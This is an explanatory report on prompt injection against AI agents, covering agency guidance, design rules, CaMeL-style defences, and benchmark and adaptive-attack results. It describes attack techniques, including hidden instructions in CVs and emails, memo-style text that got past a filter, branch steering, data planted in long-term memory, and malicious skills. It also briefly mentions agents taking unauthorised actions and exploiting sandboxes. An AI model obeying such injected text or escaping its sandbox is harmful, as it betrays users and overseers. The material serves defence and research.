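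Open-weight developers deliberately give up the ability to correct every copy of a model themselves. The White House encourages open-weight releases to help start-ups, researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a supplier. The developer can still publish a corrected model, as a software company publishes a patch. A business that fears hijacking has good reason to install it, but a criminal who wants the model to write malware will keep the old version or retrain the new one until its safeguards are gone.

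OpenAI accepts part of this point. Its statement on safety says that before a developer shares the weights of an increasingly capable model, it should consider how a malicious person could modify them, including through further training. So even OpenAI, a leading advocate of learning from use, wants some security work on open-weight models done before release.

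## The case for limiting what an AI system may do

Hardening a model makes it fail less often, but many security specialists doubt that this will ever be enough. They argue that nobody can yet make a language model reliably resist manipulation, so the owner of an AI system should limit in advance how much harm it could do if hijacked. A company that takes this view still tries to keep malicious emails away from its assistant, but it puts more effort into ensuring that an assistant hijacked by one cannot send, delete or pay for anything important.

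### The argument from SQL injection

Britain's NCSC argued for limiting what AI systems may do in December 2025, partly to correct its own earlier view. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the agency had said two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix.

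A language model cannot receive commands and data separately, as a database can. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the recruiter has no way to ensure that the model treats the CV only as material to score. Filtering the text, labelling it as data or retraining the model would only lower the odds of a successful attack.

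David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, one that developers cannot fix as they would an ordinary deputy. A developer should assume that anyone who can give the model text to read could end up using every tool it has. If the recruiter's model can only score CVs, the worst outcome is a wasted interview, but if it can also send email, a candidate might obtain everyone else's application.

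The practical advice is to make attacks less likely and, above all, less damaging. To reduce the damage, David C favours *deterministic safeguards*, which are limits that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. If the remaining risk is more than the organisation can tolerate, a language model may be the wrong tool.

The history of SQL injection makes limiting what an AI system may do more urgent. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had defences. Better defaults and methods made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. If anything, the comparison understates the risk, because websites had a cure to adopt and generative AI does not.

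Sources differ on how certain the premise is. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the parent of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, had taken a firmer line by September 2026, judging by the headline of iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. Because of how models work, developers can't get the kind of guarantee a database offers, but attacks won't necessarily keep succeeding often. OpenAI reports that its 2026 models are much harder to hijack than earlier ones. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST also thinks developers can harden AI systems, aiming to make attacks more difficult and costly rather than to eliminate every flaw.

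The case for limiting what an AI system may do depends on the number of attempts and how much harm a single failure can do. Suppose a prompt injection works once in 10,000 attempts, and an attacker emails a million people who use the same assistant. About 100 of those attempts would succeed. That might be tolerable if the worst the assistant can do is write a bad summary, but not if it can make payments.

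### Three rules for an email assistant

Suppose an assistant can search an employee's mailbox, read new messages from anyone and send replies. A stranger sends the employee a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the latest contract. Three rules of thumb would restrict the assistant in different ways.

The simplest rule, which David C recommends, came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something, its privileges drop to those of the person who wrote it. Once the assistant opens the stranger's message, it can't open the contract, because the stranger can't. The rule would also have stopped the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

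The rule may not protect a contract that is already in the prompt when a stranger's message arrives. Strangers can send email, so an assistant with only a stranger's privileges could still send the contract out. To prevent this, the developer would have to start a fresh session for the stranger's message or block sending as well. The software also has to identify who wrote each piece of text, which is awkward when a colleague forwards a stranger's email.

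The second rule is to avoid giving an agent three capabilities that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes as dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data. A developer who chooses to remove outside communication has to find every route by which data could leave. Copilot couldn't send email, but it leaked data through the address of an image. The rule also covers only theft. An assistant that can delete messages but has no way to communicate would follow this rule, and a stranger could still make it empty the inbox.

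The third rule closes that gap. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from a similar assistant, called Email-Bot, and broadens external communication to include changing anything. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* adds an exception for agents that need all three, which should work under supervision, such as human approval. The table applies the rule to the email assistant.

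| Properties kept | What the assistant can do | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Read all mail and write summaries, without sending or changing anything | Distort a summary or hide an urgent message |
| Private data and outside action | Search the mailbox and send replies, reading only mail from trusted colleagues | Take over a colleague's account, or get a colleague to forward a malicious message |
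| Untrusted input and outside action | Answer a public enquiries address, with no access to employees' mail or files | Send fraudulent replies from the company's address |

A diagram accompanying the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels each of these pairs "Safe". The last column of the table shows that this label is too generous, although Meta presents the rule only as a way to avoid the worst consequences. The rule also applies only within one session, so a stranger's instruction could enter the assistant's long-term memory on Monday and take effect on Friday, when the assistant is reading no outside mail. The rule guards against this only if the developer counts the memory as untrustworthy input.

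These rules have to be enforced outside the model, because an attacker could persuade the model to ignore its standing instructions. Specialists from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) say that "the model is never the control". Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes their alternative. The search software checks what the employee may see and filters the results before they reach the model. A separate program checks every request the model makes to a tool and refuses any that no rule permits. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults to agents.

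OpenAI argues for hardening products in use, and its advice to business customers is compatible with limiting what an AI system may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there.

### What the agencies recommend for agents

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should start with little access, extend it as test results allow, and withdraw it after failures. According to Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the NCSC wrote more bluntly in its own post about the guidance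 that an agent isn't ready for use if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

Several of the agencies' detailed recommendations would have prevented the losses in their own scenarios. Checking permissions at every request would have stopped the attacker who exploited a customer-support agent's old approval. Having a person review any request to delete logs before an agent carries it out would have saved the firewall logs that an insider persuaded an agent to erase. They also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that an agent that reads be separate from one that acts.

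For high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network, the agencies want a person to approve each one in advance. They insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If the email assistant could decide, a stranger who had hijacked it could make it treat forwarding a contract as routine.

The agencies conclude that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

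Taken literally, this advice rules out most email assistants, since company mailboxes contain contracts, salaries and complaints. ASD (2026) gave individuals much the same advice in August. Yet the agencies also explain how several agents and a person should jointly approve high-stakes actions, and an organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would seldom need such approval. They probably expect organisations to move on to riskier work, and they note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but set no threshold for "low-risk", so a company keen to deploy an agent can set its own.

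### Sandboxes and the software around the model

The NCSC issued further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. The advice's main recommendation is to run agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that controls which files, machines and network addresses they can reach.

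Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of how to limit an agent. Where possible, the agent's sandbox should allow only network connections on an approved list. The NCSC describes four levels of restriction, from an agent with unrestricted network access to one with no outside connection and a model that runs locally. A separate program can add passwords to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds a password it could leak. Operators should be able to "pull the plug" at once, which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the program. The NCSC also suggests running new agents only during office hours at first, when people are around to watch them.

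A sandbox suits a coding agent better than an email assistant. The assistant has to reach the mail server, so the server will be on the approved list, and a hijacked assistant can send a stolen contract through it. The owner still needs one of the three rules to govern what the assistant sends. The NCSC also warns that an agent might find and exploit a flaw in its sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

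These limits work whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour, so nobody has to identify the cause first. A block on mass deletion protects the inbox both from a stranger's hidden instruction and from an assistant that would empty it because that is the quickest way to tidy up. The limits do much less against misuse, because a malicious operator also sets the agent's permissions. In Operation Snowball, the operator wanted the agent to have its hacking tools.

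The *harness* is the software around a model that plans tasks, calls tools and checks results. In a July update about searching for software flaws, ASD (2026) argued that the engineered system, and not the model alone, determines what AI can do. A good harness with mid-range models can match a top model at this task. The harness also passes the model's requests to its tools, which makes it a natural place to enforce limits. In September, ASD followed up with guidance on how the harness affects the security of agents.

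Some of the same precautions apply to tests carried out before a product exists. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, covers tests in which developers give an agent tools or network access, or switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. ASD advises developers to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. Tests may need to be contained because an agent can affect outside systems, as happened when one published a malicious package to a public registry during an evaluation.

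### How the advice changed after 2023

Much of this applies the 2023 argument to the whole system. The original guidelines already advised providers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, and to put fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. The six agencies wrote in 2026 that securing agents "begins at the design stage".

The 2023 guidelines did not rank security above a product's other requirements. In 2026 the agencies explicitly put containment ahead of efficiency, but only for agents and only until the field matures.

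The 2023 guidelines placed responsibility for security mainly with the provider, but with an agent, many of the decisions that matter belong to the organisation that installs it, which chooses the mailboxes and accounts to connect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the work in a similar way. Developers continue to defend their models against prompt injection, and the organisations that deploy agents can use sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring. This division suits the developers, but it has some justification, since they can't know which of a customer's files are sensitive. It also leaves a customer such as a dental practice with work that the 2023 guidelines meant to spare it, unless the seller of the assistant sets tight limits by default.

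### Do the limits make agents useless?

An email assistant is worth having because it can read private data and outside messages. Willison himself calls access to private data one of the most common purposes of tools. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people do not yet appreciate how many uses the trifecta restricts. Peter Vincent, chief technology officer of Outerlimit, which sells an alternative approach to securing agents, says plans to restrict access meet resistance because businesses want their employees to use these systems. He still accepts, in *The key to agentic security*, that an agent's access is what makes it dangerous. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes agents connected to email, customer records and finance systems at a time when many firms have little idea what their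 AI is doing.

Strict limits could backfire if employees turn to tools their employer hasn't approved. Help Net Security cites IBM research from 2025 in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Some of that difference may reflect careless organisations, which would have had expensive breaches anyway.

How much usefulness a limit removes depends on the task. An assistant that summarises mail and drafts replies keeps most of its value if the employee has to press "send", but an assistant told to "clear my inbox" loses nearly all of its value if the employee has to approve each action. The developer can choose a limit between these extremes, such as letting the assistant reply only to people the employee has written to before, or file messages but not permanently delete them. The AWS and SANS specialists would let low-impact actions run unattended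 when the system is confident about them. They would send high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score, which is essential because a hijacked model can be very confident.

These compromises won't satisfy someone who wants an assistant to run the whole inbox alone. David C would answer that this may be a bad use of a language model for now. An employee might accept the risk, but the mailbox also contains other people's secrets.

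### Do people read what they approve?

Meta's exception for supervised agents, like the agencies' advice on high-impact actions, relies on people to catch a bad request. Evoke Security (2025) objects that this "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Someone who has approved fifty harmless replies in a morning will probably not read the fifty-first. The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. At least one developer is moving away from constant approvals. Willison's page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that Anthropic made "auto mode", which lets users skip approving each action, the default in its coding tool Claude Code on several paid plans.

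Approval also covers only the actions that someone thought to list. In EchoLeak, Copilot never sent anything that an employee could have refused.

The best way to keep people from approving requests without reading them is to ask less often. An employee who sees two requests a month, both for payments to new suppliers, has a reason to read them. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should also generate the request and display the real recipient and attachment, because a hijacked model could describe an email that leaks a contract as a routine reply.

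For many other actions, the ability to undo them may protect people better than a request for permission. The agencies list reversibility among their controls, and the NCSC distinguishes between people who approve each action beforehand and people who watch and step in when needed. The assistant could move unwanted messages to a folder that keeps them for thirty days, so the employee could check them when convenient. The employee can't recall a contract from a stranger's inbox, so it makes more sense to ask for their approval before the assistant sends something.

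## Can takeover be designed out, and at what cost in usefulness?

Limiting what an agent may do makes it safer but often less useful. Since 2024 researchers have measured this trade-off by attacking agents as they carry out tasks, and the results are relevant to all three positions. If rules outside the model can stop attacks and leave the agent useful, the case for settling those rules at the design stage and limiting what the system may do is strong. If training can make models resist nearly every attack, the case for hardening them while they are in use is stronger.

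### How researchers measure hijacking

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent does ordinary jobs using data that contains an attacker's text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four workplaces: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack chat server; a travel agency; and a bank. There are 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to email out a security code. Pairing every task with every goal from the same workplace produces 629 test cases, including 144 from the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairings for the version it describes.

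The attacker's text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what the agent did. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The benchmark's usefulness score is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Its attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so the two numbers have to be read together.

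In 2024, even the best models completed less than 66 per cent of the tasks, and attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in less than 25 per cent of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, because weaker models that obeyed an injection often failed at the attacker's task too.

AgentDojo came with a few ready-made attacks, including a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. The paper warns that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one attack, and it anticipates that other researchers will add new ones. Many researchers have since published defences they tested only against fixed attacks, so a low attack success rate means little unless the attackers could change their approach.

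### One request, step by step

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to make hijacking impossible by design. Suppose an employee types, "Find Bob's email address in the general channel and tell him the meeting is at 3pm." An attacker has posted a message in that channel giving a false address for Bob and telling any AI assistant to forward the payroll file. An ordinary agent would read the channel, so the attacker's message would be in its prompt when it decided what to do next.

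*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how CaMeL handles a request of this kind. A *privileged* model receives only the employee's words. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address, and sends the message to that address. The program is complete before anything opens the channel, so the attacker's message cannot add a step that forwards the payroll file.

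A second, *quarantined* model reads the channel and returns an email address. The attacker may well fool this model into returning the false address, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything, and the privileged model never sees the channel's text.

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. The address's label shows that it came from the channel, while the words "Meeting at 3pm" count as trusted because they come from the employee's request.

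Before the message goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the action. A policy that allows messages only to addresses from trusted sources would block this message.

The same policy would block the message even when there is no attacker, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel and has the same label. The employee's request depends on untrusted text, so the company has to either relax the policy, perhaps by accepting any address at its own domain, or have the employee confirm the address. Much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from requests like this.

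If the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right, untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan or supply a value where a policy forbids it. But CaMeL does not check whether the text is true. If the employee asks for a summary of the channel, the quarantined model writes it, and the attacker can make that model leave out an urgent warning or include an invented one. The employee may then do what the attacker wants by hand.

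Untrusted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this *branch steering*. If a plan pays small invoices automatically and sends large ones to a manager, an attacker who controls the amount on an invoice can choose the automatic branch and avoid the manager without adding any action to the plan.

Someone also has to write the policies for each tool. The assistant's maker knows the tools, but only the customer knows which suppliers it pays and which files are secret. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows how much depends on these policies. Its attacks, which plant false data instead of instructions, succeeded in 23.1 per cent of cases against CaMeL with its normal tracking and policies, and in none when CaMeL also tracked indirect influences between values. But the paper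 warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

### The price of the rules

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of tasks using one model and 71 per cent using the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 per cent using either model.

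The policy checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but they also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Without them, only five of 622 completed runs ended in a successful attack, because separating the planning model from untrusted text already blocked most attacks.

Garby and colleagues explain why the separation is effective. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never involve. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions has no step for sending money, so the attacker has no payment to redirect. The policies matter in the other 47 cases, such as a request to pay a bill, where the plan already includes a payment and the attacker only has to change the recipient.

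The exact percentages are uncertain. With only 16 banking tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 37.5 per cent extends about 27 points either way. The direction of the result is more certain, because Garby and colleagues also cite a separate test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences across five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because it writes a whole program where other agents would only pick a tool.

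The interpreter can also have faults. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when that change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, so the program can reveal the secret by emailing the variable to anyone. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

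An outsider would struggle to exploit the first fault, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the outsider's text. The fault is more dangerous when a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, because CaMeL treats the request as trusted. Either way, a design's guarantees hold only if the code that enforces them works correctly.

CaMeL's results strongly support limiting what an AI system may do. They also support building in security at the design stage, because a company whose assistant already reads everything in a single prompt would have to rebuild it to separate the two models. But if the checks stopped a bank's assistant from doing almost half of what it could do for customers, the bank would probably switch them off.

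### Restricting the job instead

A developer can also avoid building a general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend more limited agents and describe six patterns for building them so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger any harmful action.

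| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model choosing anything outside a fixed list of actions, or reading their results | Very little, but the agent cannot act on what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | Untrusted text changing the list of actions once the plan exists | Change the content of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | One document affecting how the agent handles another | Get a malicious file counted as an invoice |
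| Dual model | The model with tools reading untrusted text, and the model that reads it using tools | Change a value that the reading model extracts, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text changing a program that the model has already written | Change the data that the program works on |
| Context minimisation | The user's original words influencing the final answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

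CaMeL follows the fifth pattern and builds on the fourth. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the second, fourth and fifth. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to the boss could settle its plan before it opens the calendar. A malicious calendar entry could then put nonsense in the email but couldn't change who receives it.

The patterns don't reduce usefulness when the job is already narrow. A customer-service chatbot that only links people to their last order or to the password page works just as well from a fixed list. The patterns reduce usefulness most when the customer wants an assistant that can handle any request.

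### Designs that lose less

Several designs from 2026 try to keep CaMeL's protection without its loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which first practises its plan in a simulated bank, where nothing it reads can come from an attacker. The planning model can also *endorse* specific untrusted values in advance. For example, if the user asks it to pay a bill, it can decide before opening the bill to accept the amount given there.

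With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks, twice what CaMeL scored with its checks on. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both failures came from the same case, in which the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent followed the attacker's instructions by doing what the user had asked.

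This attack failed without endorsement, but Randori's score also fell by about 10 to 12 points on the two models that Garby and colleagues tested this way. Endorsement lets the system do more by having a model decide which untrusted data to accept. That model has read nothing from the attacker, so the system is safer than an ordinary agent, but the model cannot check whether a bill it has not yet seen is genuine.

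*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, in which the agent writes its actions in a restricted form of Scala. Secret files reach the agent's program in a sealed container. The program can pass the container to a trusted model and get back a sealed summary, but the compiler rejects any program that might send the contents elsewhere. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the containers, the weaker model revealed secrets in eight of eleven cases where the user directly asked for them or posed as someone entitled to them.

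Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in performance. On simulated customer-service work, their agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than agents using ordinary tools, and on a coding benchmark one model dropped from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. But those tests mainly show that agents can write Scala without losing ability. They contain no attackers, so they provide little evidence of how much usefulness is lost by refusing risky uses of untrusted data. On AgentDojo, where such refusals do reduce usefulness, the system blocked every injection but one and was only about as useful as CaMeL.

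*ROPE* (2026) is the most promising of the successors on harder tasks. It allows a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can be traced back to the user. Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 43.3 per cent of tasks, against 46.7 per cent with no defence, while the attack success rate fell from 59.1 to 2.9 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion dropped further, from 36.7 to 25 per cent, and the attack success rate fell from 50.5 to 0.7 per cent.

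These numbers warrant caution because ROPE's lead developer also led the test, and both models are well behind today's best. The same test shows how poorly results carry over from one benchmark to another. A rival defence, Progent, lowered scores by at most seven points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it completed 6.7 per cent of tasks with one model and 1.7 per cent with the other.

CaMeL can also waste work because it checks its policies as it goes, so a long job may fail at the last step for lack of approval. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before it runs and, if an approval is missing, has the model revise it. The extension can also enforce rules about the whole job, for instance that the agent must close every ticket it opens. However, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

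These designs show that the loss of usefulness is not fixed. CaMeL's poor banking score is partly a result of its particular policies, and better engineering has already recovered some of the loss.

### Vague requests

How much the user leaves for the agent to decide may matter more than which defence is used. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the most precise group, the user gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one stated in the request. In the middle group, the user names the action but leaves the agent to find a detail, as with "pay the bill in this file". In the vaguest group, even the action comes from someone else's text, as when the user tells the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

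With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack succeeded in 43.3 per cent of the precise tasks, 63.9 per cent of the middle group and 87.5 per cent of the vaguest. Filters didn't remove the difference. PIGuard, for example, blocked the fixed attack completely, but when the attacker could adapt, 17.3 per cent of attacks got through on precise tasks and 54.2 per cent on the vaguest. An agent working through a to-do list is meant to act on its entries, so an attacker can add one without it looking like an attack.

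Progent, ROPE and DRIFT, which all restrict an agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent in all three groups. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by limiting the agent to read-only tools on many of the vaguest tasks. This prevents a hijacked agent from making payments, but it also prevents the agent from carrying out the user's to-do list.

"Clear my inbox" belongs in the vaguest group, because the emails determine which replies to write and which messages to file. No label can separate a stranger's legitimate request from a malicious one when the user has told the agent to deal with strangers' requests. Limits such as reversible deletions would reduce the damage from a takeover but wouldn't rule one out. By Ma and colleagues' classification, the user leaves the agent to find at least one detail or the action itself in 12 of the 16 banking tasks. This probably explains much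 of CaMeL's low score on the banking tasks.

### Defences inside the model

Filters and training are attractive because they leave the agent's tools intact. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences, most of them with reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

They argued that earlier tests were too easy because the attacks did not respond to the defence. An *adaptive* attack revises its text after each attempt, as OpenAI's automated attacker does. They used several such programs and picked the one most likely to succeed against each defence.

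| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording that stresses the real task or forbids harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success in more than 95% of attacked tasks |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success in 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Success in 71% against PIGuard and more than 90% against the others |
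| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; success in up to 95% against MELON |

Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The winning attack presented the malicious task as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the request gave the agent no reason to doubt this. An attack that got past a filter was worded like an ordinary office memo about a supposed company policy that required deleting a certain file whenever someone moved a meeting.

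The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario. Where a direct comparison was possible, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the participants, taken together, 100 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on their attackers' computing power and let those attacking filters see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending email normally can't see. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker only a count of successes and six rounds of revision, and PIGuard still let through 28 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The two results are only roughly comparable because the models differ, but even the weaker attacker did far better than PIGuard's perfect score against fixed attacks would suggest.

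The study provides less evidence about limits on what an agent may do, because none of the twelve defences works like CaMeL. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, so their failure is more relevant to misuse than to hijacking.

Some forms of hardening may still work. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks has a long record of failure, while training against new attacks generated as training proceeds has given meaningful protection in image recognition. OpenAI's hardening loop uses the second approach.

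*SecPO* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights trained to resist attacks, and compares it with Meta-SecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. On AgentDojo, the strongest adaptive attack available succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time against the new model and 78.8 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The worst result from three different adaptive attacks was 13.3 per cent for the new model and 94 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. The developers say their model is as secure as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they estimate is at least a hundred times larger.

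This is evidence for those who favour hardening in use. A year earlier, a strong adaptive attack broke nearly every trained defence, and now a fairly small model resists most such attacks while keeping access to its tools. But all the training took place in a laboratory, so the result supports continued hardening more than early release. An attack that succeeds in 8.8 per cent of cases would still be alarming if the agent had access to a bank account.

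### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate sounds reassuring until the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. To keep the total risk from 100 attempts below 1 per cent, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

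Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that has ignored an email once will probably ignore an identical copy, so an attacker who keeps resending the same email does worse than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each attempt, as adaptive attacks do, may do better. The provider can also stop the attempts if it notices the early failures and blocks the sender, although that is hard when they come from many addresses and go to different companies.

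Two developers could therefore report the same percentage for models with very different levels of security if one counts single attempts and the other counts attacked tasks. The *SecPO* figure of 8.8 per cent appears to be based on up to 800 attempts per task, judging by the name of its measure, ASR@800. If so, the failure rate per attempt is far lower.

The calculation is one of the best arguments for deterministic safeguards. If ordinary code blocks every payment to a new account, no such payment will go through, however many times an attacker tries. But if a mistake in the rule leaves a gap, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

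A developer can't tell from testing alone which of these situations applies. In the 47 harder banking cases, Randori resisted all 141 attacks with two of its models, but Garby and colleagues calculate that the true resistance rate could still be as low as 92.4 per cent. To be confident in a rule, a developer has to examine the code. Garby and colleagues went further and gave a computer-checked proof of their interpreter's central property.

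### Four agents that people use

Benchmarks leave out much of what goes wrong in an ordinary installation. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, along with three similar agents. These agents can read files, run commands, answer messages and install new abilities, called *skills*, that other people write. By spring 2026, a few months after its release, OpenClaw had over 100 publicly listed security flaws.

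The study compares an agent to an operating system, the software that controls what every program on a computer may do. An operating system guards against careless users by keeping programs apart and checking each request for a protected file, whatever the user has clicked on. Pirch and colleagues want an agent's software to treat the language model likewise, as a user who may already have been deceived. Britain's NCSC took a similar view when it called models inherently confusable.

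Researchers tried 16 attacks on four AI agents, some through a malicious skill and others through messages from a person with permission to talk to the agent. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a protective layer. Seven succeeded against IronClaw, a rewrite with security as its main goal, and seven against Nanobot, which keeps its code short, though a few of the attacks didn't apply to these two.

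Many of these flaws have familiar remedies. IronClaw and Nanobot blocked most or all of the attacks on protected files and settings by running tools in a sandbox. A list of approved web addresses stopped NemoClaw from fetching pages for the attacker. Logs that programs can add to but not erase would have preserved the evidence that attackers deleted from three of the agents. All four agents let one user extract another's secrets because none kept users' sessions apart. Operating systems have done this for decades.

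Other abilities remain insecure by design. All four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same prompt. Processors can mark an area of memory as data and block anything stored there from running, but language models have no dependable equivalent. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages and chooses its own next steps will therefore stay open to manipulation, however good its sandbox is.

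When Pirch and colleagues replaced the original model with GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks on OpenClaw, an agent with few other protections, dropped from 16 to five. They hadn't rewritten the attacks for the new model, so a determined attacker would probably do better, but the more resistant model clearly helped. On IronClaw, six of the seven attacks still worked. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks.

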